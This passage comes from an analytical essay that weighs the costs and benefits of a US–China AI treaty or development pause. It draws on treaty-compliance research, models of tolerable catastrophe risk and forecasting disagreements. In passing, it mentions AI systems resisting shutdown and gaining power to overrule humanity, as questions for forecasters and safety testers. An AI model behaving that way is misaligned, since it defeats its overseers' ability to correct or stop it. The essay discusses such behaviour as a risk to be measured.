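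The baseline risk, p₀, should be the risk in worlds where governments would adopt the treaty. If governments sign only after a scare, those worlds are more dangerous than average. Raising p₀ from 25% to 40% increases the expected risk reduction in the example from 0.65 to 1.04 percentage points.

### How much compliance a treaty needs

Adopting the treaty lowers the risk only if k × r is greater than (1 − k) × h, which means

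k > h / (h + r) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 16.7%

If compliance is less likely than that, the treaty does harm. At 10%, for example, it would raise the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Including the ledger's costs raises the threshold. If they amount to four points whether or not governments comply, the chance of compliance has to be above 43%.

The 17% threshold is low because the example assumes that a broken treaty does little damage. Forethought's warning about failed deals suggests a larger h. If a breakdown raised the risk from 25% to 50%, the chance of compliance would have to exceed 67% even before counting costs, and the treaty in the example would not meet that threshold.

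This condition does not include the chance of adoption. Doubt that governments will ever sign a treaty may be a good reason not to spend time on it, but it is not a reason to vote against it.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The example's 10% for adoption lies within the 5–20% that *Plan A* gives for something like its own plan. That range dates from July 2026, before the autumn's diplomacy between the U.S. and China. In late September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held talks on AI, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Days later they announced their "Super Intelligence Dialogue", "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI.

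Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before he travelled to Shenzhen in November that the two sides want to use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

The understanding about military decisions that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is also vague. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that American officials have not said whether a person would have to approve every strike or only the overall operation. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Bessent's version covers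 more kinds of military action.

The rivalry continued alongside the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the United States must stay ahead.

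In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But Trump would not accept rules that "destroy trillions of dollars of value". By Jones's formulas, delaying a safe AI by one year could cost Americans more than $12 trillion, even if AI brought only economic growth. Taken literally, Trump's condition would therefore rule out even a short pause.

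Some American politicians want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. For now, the talks make an agreement on testing or incident reports look more likely, but they provide little evidence about whether the two governments would accept a cap.

### Whether states keep their promises or promise little

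The legal scholar Louis Henkin claimed that nearly all countries obey nearly all of international law nearly all the time. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, point out that nobody has shown this and that a test would be hard to design. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Anyone measuring Iraq's compliance would have to decide how much weight to give each invasion and each border it respected.

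Chayes and Chayes nevertheless think it useful to assume that states tend to comply. Reconsidering every commitment takes time that officials would rather spend on urgent problems, so they follow the existing rule unless circumstances clearly change. An official who wants to break a treaty has to persuade a bureaucracy that follows rules by default. States can also refuse to sign treaties that go against their interests, and negotiating a treaty can change how they see their interests.

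Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom violate treaties deliberately. States more often fall short because a treaty is ambiguous, because they lack the means to carry it out, or because conditions change. Chayes and Chayes therefore favor clearer procedures for settling disputes, practical help and transparency over punishment. Clearer dispute procedures would matter for an AI treaty because the United States and China could both sincerely promise human control of military AI and still disagree about whether human approval of a whole operation is enough.

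Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but doubt that they would comply as well with more demanding ones. They compare states to school orchestras. A school board member might find that an orchestra that rarely rehearses plays as few wrong notes as one that rehearses often, and conclude that rehearsals are useless. She would be missing that the first orchestra had switched to easier music. States can likewise choose treaties that require little of them.

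Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to depart a long way from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each set tariffs of 100% without a treaty. To deter cheating on a 5% cut, each country has to threaten to suspend the treaty for two periods after a violation. Deeper cuts require longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even a threat to cancel the treaty permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

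By this definition, a pause would be a very deep treaty for two countries that would otherwise race, so the good record of ordinary treaties is weak evidence for a high k. The tariff threat also works only because the victim can still retaliate after discovering the violation, which might not be possible if a breakout gave the cheater a decisive lead.

Punishment need not be written into the treaty. According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, the same article finds that some American and Soviet arms agreements had no formal penalties, but both sides expected a dramatic violation to bring retaliation. This expectation helped them comply. The United States and China could make similar threats, as they do in Gan's model of a pause.

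Even perfect compliance may not be due to the treaty. In "Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?" (2005), Jana von Stein studied countries that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments. After allowing for hidden differences between countries that made the promise and countries that did not, she found that the promise had little effect and that most countries that signed would have kept their payments free anyway. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that year that a treaty can both attract willing countries and restrain them. Using matching, as Fuhrmann and Lupu later did for the NPT, they still found that the promise made a difference.

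If von Stein is right about a treaty, its k is high and its r is close to zero, because members would have behaved the same way without it. Rules that are too weak can produce the same combination. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling convention fully respected its quotas, but whale numbers collapsed because the quotas were too high. AI developers could similarly obey a limit on computing power that still allowed them to build a dangerous system.

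### How well treaties work on average

The largest review of treaty effects suggests that many treaties accomplish little. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. They pooled 199 estimates from 82 higher-quality studies, covering 53 treaties that each had more than two member countries.

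Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, study co-author Mathieu Poirier answered "Not really" when asked whether treaties work.

Some treaties were associated with harm. In their policy brief *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, whereas the main postwar trade agreement was associated with less. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

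The review also compared treaties by how they hold members to account. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, appeared to work better. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no measurable difference. The researchers had planned a comparison by enforcement in advance, in the review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, but the definition there was broader and included publicly shaming violators.

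The evidence for enforcement is still limited. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the evidence therefore comes from two treaties. That is too little to support Poirier and Hoffman's advice that future treaties without enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

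An analyst cannot take r directly from the review either. To compare outcomes as different as trade and health, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A study with four times as much data usually has half the standard error, so it produces twice the Z-statistic for the same effect. A Z-statistic therefore measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is. Studies with little data can also miss a real effect.

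Individual treaties can also differ greatly from the average. The Montreal Protocol belongs to a category with no measurable effect on average, although production of the chemicals it banned fell almost to zero. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that one security treaty reduced the pursuit of nuclear weapons by 83%. The review covered only treaties with more than two members, so it left out bilateral arms control, the closest model for a deal between the United States and China.

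The review therefore gives reason to doubt a high r for an AI treaty that relies on reporting and good will. It is weaker evidence about a pause in which each side would restart development after catching the other cheating, because inspections would then trigger a penalty. Forecasters expect much larger effects from such a deal. Greenblatt's revised estimates imply that it would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 58%, but they rest on judgment about a treaty nobody has tried.

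### Ambitious treaties are harder to adopt and to keep

Multiplying the factors gives a misleading answer if an analyst estimates each one for a different kind of treaty. The next table compares three treaties, assuming a 25% baseline risk. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Treaty | Chance of adoption | Chance of compliance | Cut if kept | Rise if broken | Benefit once adopted | Expected benefit |
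|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing and incident reports | 40% | 90% | 5% | 1% | 1.1 points | 0.44 points |
| Cap on development (main example) | 10% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 6.5 points | 0.65 points |
| Ban lasting decades | 2% | 40% | 90% | 30% | 4.5 points | 0.09 points |

An advocate who combines the modest treaty's chances of adoption and compliance with the ban's effects would get an expected benefit of 7.8 points, 12 times as much as any of the three treaties offers.

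The factors can also be linked so that multiplying their averages understates a treaty's benefit. Suppose relations between the two countries are equally likely to become friendly or hostile. If they are friendly, the chance of adopting the cap is 19% and the chance of compliance is 80%. If they are hostile, the figures are 1% and 40%. The averages are 10% and 60%, as in the main example. But nearly all adoptions happen when relations are friendly, so the chance of compliance after adoption is 78%, and the expected benefit is 0.92 points instead of 0.65.

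### Long chains and missing branches

Dividing adoption into many steps can make almost any treaty look impossible if the estimate ignores how completing one step makes the next more likely. Two governments might have to open talks, agree on limits, agree on inspections, sign, win approval at home and bring the treaty into force. If each step has a 60% chance, the chance of completing all six is 4.7%. But governments that have already agreed on limits and inspections are likely to sign. If the chances rise from 60% for the first step to 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% for the others, the chance of completing all six is 24%.

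Some steps also have alternatives. A forecaster might include a vote in the US Senate, which must consent to what American law calls a treaty. But as Chayes and Chayes explain, presidents can conclude other international agreements without that procedure, usually with authorization from Congress, so a chain that requires the Senate's consent leaves out this route.

The formula also leaves out agreements that fall short of the main proposal. If the modest agreement in the table is an alternative to the cap, with its own 40% chance of adoption, the two together have an expected benefit of 1.09 points. An analyst who considered only the cap would miss two-fifths of that benefit.

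Informal restraint can instead reduce the value a treaty adds. If the United States and China would slow down somewhat even without a treaty, lowering the baseline risk from 25% to 20%, the benefit of adopting the cap would fall from 6.5 percentage points to 5.2.

Compliance can also be partial. Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty needs an acceptable level of compliance, and that the right level depends on what the treaty protects. The ozone layer could tolerate a few years of illegal CFC production. An AI treaty could tolerate late reports or small unregistered data centres, but perhaps not one secret project close to superintelligence.

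### Working towards a treaty

A campaign for a treaty deserves credit only for the change it makes to the chance of adoption. Suppose it raises that chance from 10% to 11%. Adopting the treaty would bring 6.5 points of benefit and four points of cost, so the campaign is worth

1% × (6.5 − 4) = 0.025 percentage points

That equals a one-in-4,000 reduction in the chance of catastrophe. This is a hundredth of the treaty's worth, but it could still be large relative to the cost of a campaign.

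The campaign may also have effects if no treaty follows, which is still the most likely result. If a backlash raised the risk by 0.03 points in the 89% of cases without a treaty, it would cancel the whole gain. Poirier and Hoffman add that negotiations can draw attention away from more important work, so a campaigner should compare the 0.025-point gain with what the same people could achieve in other work, such as safety research.

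On the other hand, Hoffman and colleagues' review found larger effects when studies measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave. If so, talks between the United States and China could reduce the risk somewhat even if they never produce a binding limit. However, the countries that sign might be the ones that were about to change anyway, which would produce the same pattern.

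## Which assumptions change the sign of the answer

Supporters and opponents of an AI treaty may assume different risks, expect different progress in safety research, or count costs and benefits to different people. Putting the same numbers into several analyses helps separate these disagreements.

### One pause at three levels of risk

Suppose an agreement delays superintelligence by five years, and safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10% of its current level each year. Over five years the risk falls by 41%, because 0.9^5 is 0.59. Meanwhile, people die at the rate assumed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one in 40 a year, so 88% of those alive at the start live to see the launch. A person alive today has to survive both the wait and the launch:

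personal chance = e^(−5/40) × (1 − 0.59 × baseline risk)

Humanity only has to survive the launch, so its chance is the second factor alone.

| Baseline risk | Humanity's chance, no pause | Humanity's chance, pause | Personal chance, no pause | Personal chance, pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 94% | 90% | 83% |
| 25% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 25% | 56% | 25% | 49% |

The pause improves humanity's chance in every row. For a person alive today, it does harm at a baseline of 10%, makes no difference at 25%, and nearly doubles the chance of a good outcome at 75%. These inputs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that every country complies, nothing else threatens humanity, and enforcement is free.

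The table doesn't count the years people live during the five-year wait, which average 4.7. Those years hardly matter if a successful launch gives people 1,400 more years of life, but they matter if it gives them only 60. In that case, at a 10% baseline, people would expect 54.0 more years with an immediate launch and 54.5 with the pause, so the pause would be slightly better for them too.

The harm in the first row also depends on the death rate. At the world's actual rate of about 0.76% a year, the pause slightly raises the personal chance, from 90% to 90.6%.

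### Why tolerable risk ranges from 0.28% to 97%

If the only choice is between using AI now and never using it, the highest tolerable risk is

1 − (value of the future without AI / value of the future with safe AI)

In Bostrom's simplest model, the ratio is 40 years to 1,400, or 3%, so the limit is 97%. In Growiec and Prettner's main case, a future without AI is already worth 99.72% as much as one with safe AI, which leaves a limit of 0.28%. (Their text prints this limit as 0.0028%, but their table gives the fraction 0.0028.)

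The last column of the next table shows the results of the paper's formulas for the five-year pause, again assuming that risk falls by 10% a year. The values for growth, death rates and discounting are the paper's own.

| Version | Highest tolerable risk, now or never | Baseline risk above which the pause beats launching now |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life after success | 97% | 24% |
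| Bostrom, 60 years of life after success | 33% | 8.2% |
| Jones, γ = 2, faster growth and half the death rate | 29% | 6.6% |
| Jones, γ = 2, faster growth only | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5, faster growth only | 0.28% | 0.10% |

At a baseline risk of 25%, all five versions favour the pause. At 10%, only the version with 1,400-year lives opposes it. The authors agree more about a temporary pause than one would expect from their limits for "now or never", but they still disagree about what should follow it. The pause lowers a 10% risk to 5.9%, which is still too high for either growth-only planner to use AI.

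The range is wide partly because the analyses count different people. Bostrom includes only people alive now, while Growiec and Prettner's planner values a human future with no fixed end, so extinction is a much greater loss. Binder, who also considers humanity as a whole, found a risk of a few percent acceptable, which lies between the other two results.

Assumed gains in lifespan also matter. They account for the gap between Bostrom's two limits and between Jones's two. Growiec and Prettner include no such gain.

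The third reason is γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In Growiec and Prettner's results, the limit is about 45% at γ = 1 and about 0.001% at γ = 2. They also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction at a known date. At γ = 0.7, the planner would accept extinction 20 years after the AI takes over in exchange for 30% growth until then. At γ = 1.5, extinction would have to come at least 196 years after the takeover.

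Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour support them. They also test lower values, partly because a few company heads or political leaders, who may be unusually willing to take risks, may make the decision. They caution that nobody knows whether values estimated from ordinary consumption choices describe how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

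### How an enormous future can decide the calculation

In Growiec and Prettner's model, the future with safe AI has infinite value when γ = 0.7, the discount rate is 3% and growth is 30%. The planner then accepts any risk of immediate extinction short of certainty. If the discount rate is 0.2%, the future without AI also has infinite value, so the two can't be compared.

Very large finite values cause a similar problem. Suppose superintelligence would save everyone who would otherwise die during a five-year pause, which is 310 million people at current death rates. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, the pause has to cut the risk of extinction by only 0.031 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. If extinction would prevent 10^16 lives, a cut of one in 32 million is enough, so almost any claimed reduction in risk justifies the pause.

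An opponent of the pause can also appeal to the large number of possible future lives. Suppose the pause cuts extinction risk by one in a million but adds a two-in-a-million chance of a permanent ban that would prevent just as many lives. The pause then does more harm than good in expectation, and nobody can estimate either probability that precisely. A useful check is to count only people alive today, as Shulman and Thornley did for their package of safety measures. If this reverses the conclusion, the case depends on the assumed size of the future.

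### How far apart informed people are

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, and the other two were experts in the field. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

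The two groups' estimates moved very little. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their changes. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

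If the baseline risk is 20%, the five-year pause cuts it by 8.2 percentage points, about twice the example ledger's break-even value, but if the baseline is 0.12%, the cut is only 0.05 points, far below break-even.

The gap is wider than the usual disagreement among informed people, because the institute chose participants for their opposing views. Its definition of existential catastrophe was also narrower than the ledger's, covering extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years but not a permanent loss of control that left most people alive. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

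### Changing one input or several

The simplest way to test an uncertain estimate is to change one input and hold the others fixed, but this can mislead when the inputs affect each other. The next table returns to the five-year pause, with a death rate of one in 40, and shows the percentage-point change in a living person's chance of a good outcome.

| Baseline risk | No safety progress | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 30% a year |
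|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10.6 | −7.0 | −3.2 |
| 25% | −8.8 | +0.2 | +9.5 |
| 50% | −5.9 | +12.2 | +30.8 |

Without safety progress, the pause does harm at every baseline risk (first column), so a high baseline risk alone does not justify it. An analyst who changed only the baseline, with risk falling by 10% a year, might miss this.

### Using the whole range of estimates

An analyst can also replace each single estimate with a range and calculate the result thousands of times. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a prize contest, does this for a sequence of six steps leading to catastrophe, including AI being hard to align and AI gaining enough power to overrule humanity. For the essay, 42 people who follow AI risk estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

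The author then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six numbers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. A single low answer has a large effect because no later step can raise the product. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a risk of 1.3%, even if the final step is 100%.

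The essay's headline estimate of 1.6% is a geometric mean, which is pulled down by very low values. Critics objected that decisions about expected value require the ordinary average, which the essay puts at perhaps 15%. The choice of average can decide whether a treaty passes the cost-benefit test. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, and the geometric mean, calculated from the odds, is 9%. To meet the ledger's threshold, a treaty must bring a benefit of four percentage points. A treaty that cuts the risk by two-fifths would meet it using the ordinary average, with a benefit of 10 points, but not using the geometric mean, with a benefit of 3.6.

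The critics are right about the average, because a treaty prevents the most harm in high-risk worlds. The author replied that the spread matters more than any average, and recommended preparing separate strategies for low-risk and high-risk worlds while trying to learn which one we live in. An agreement could follow this advice by tightening or relaxing its limits as evidence arrives.

The author also acknowledges that the method works badly when the answers are linked. If two steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the product of their probabilities averages 25% when they are independent, but 41% when both are always high or low together. For example, someone who doubts that AI can be aligned may also doubt that people could contain it, and the sampling breaks that link.

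### Separating ignorance from chance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, questions whether a probability is the right thing to ask for. Lohn's example is a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces you have not seen. Based on the faces you know, you might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But the evidence directly supports only one face in six, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star. Up to four faces could have stars, so the Plausibility is four in six, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

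This distinction could change how people interpret the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration. Lohn shows that the groups' starting estimates, which were 250 times apart, are mathematically compatible with the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. In that case, the sceptics would have much more evidence against catastrophe, and the worried group would simply be more ignorant. Lohn doubts this was the case, because the groups also gave different reasons for expecting or doubting a catastrophe.

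Policymakers can compare Belief and Plausibility with break-even values. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and each assigns the remaining probability to safety. One of Lohn's methods for combining their views gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Both are above the 0.10% at which Growiec and Prettner's planner would prefer the five-year pause, so their planner would not need a more precise estimate. Bostrom's threshold of 24% lies between the two, so someone using his model could not decide from this evidence alone.

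This is only a rough test. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility do not always bound the true probability, especially when experts conflict. Combining the same two experts' judgments by a second method gives 4.2% for both measures. If the experts treat the remaining probability as unknown instead of assigning it to safety, Belief rises to 32% and Plausibility to 100%. Analysts would therefore have to ask experts how much they do not know, and Lohn concedes that the answers might be no more accurate than probabilities.

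### The inputs that most often reverse a conclusion

The ranking below is a judgment based on the AI analyses described so far, which are too few and too similar for an exact count.

| Rank | Input | A conclusion it reverses | Could evidence narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline risk | Whether a five-year pause helps people alive today | Slowly |
| 2 | Safety progress during the delay | Whether slower development lowers the risk | Partly |
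| 3 | Who counts | Whether a pause is worthwhile at a 10% baseline | No |
| 4 | Whether rivals keep to the agreement | Whether restraint by one country makes the world safer | Partly |
| 5 | When the danger ends | Whether waiting exposes humanity to more risk | Partly |

Baseline risk comes first because almost every analysis has a level of risk below which an agreement is not worthwhile. Evidence about this risk may come slowly. The adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find AI systems capable of dangerous independent action, such as resisting being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two sides by only 1.2 points. Safety tests on a finished system might reveal more, but in Bostrom's model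 such tests usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

Estimates of safety progress also vary widely. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, a relative fall of 47%. With a baseline risk of 10% and an annual death rate of one in 40, a one-year pause that cut the risk by the same proportion would raise a living person's chance of a good outcome from 90% to 92.3%. If the pause cut the risk by only a tenth, the chance would fall to 88.8%. Researchers could measure how quickly they fix dangerous behaviour in current systems and whether the fixes still work in stronger ones, though the results might not hold for superintelligence.

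Who should count in the analysis is a moral question. A survey could measure how much risk people would accept for themselves or their descendants, and a government might adopt that level, but the results would not be evidence that the level was morally right.

The assumed probability of compliance can also change the sign. If a breakdown would raise the risk from 25% to 40%, the five-year pause lowers the overall risk only if compliance is at least 59% likely. Before signing, governments could test inspection methods on real data centers and record how often inspectors miss hidden chips, though they would learn less about whether a rival intends to cheat.

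The last input is whether launching superintelligence would end other dangers, such as nuclear war. Suppose these dangers carry a 0.5% risk of extinction each year. If a successful launch would end them, as Binder assumes, the five-year pause improves humanity's chance of survival only if the baseline AI risk is above 5.8%. If they would continue after the launch, the pause helps at any baseline AI risk. We could learn from incident reports how dangerous existing AI systems are to keep in use, but nobody can observe before a launch whether superintelligence would prevent a nuclear war.
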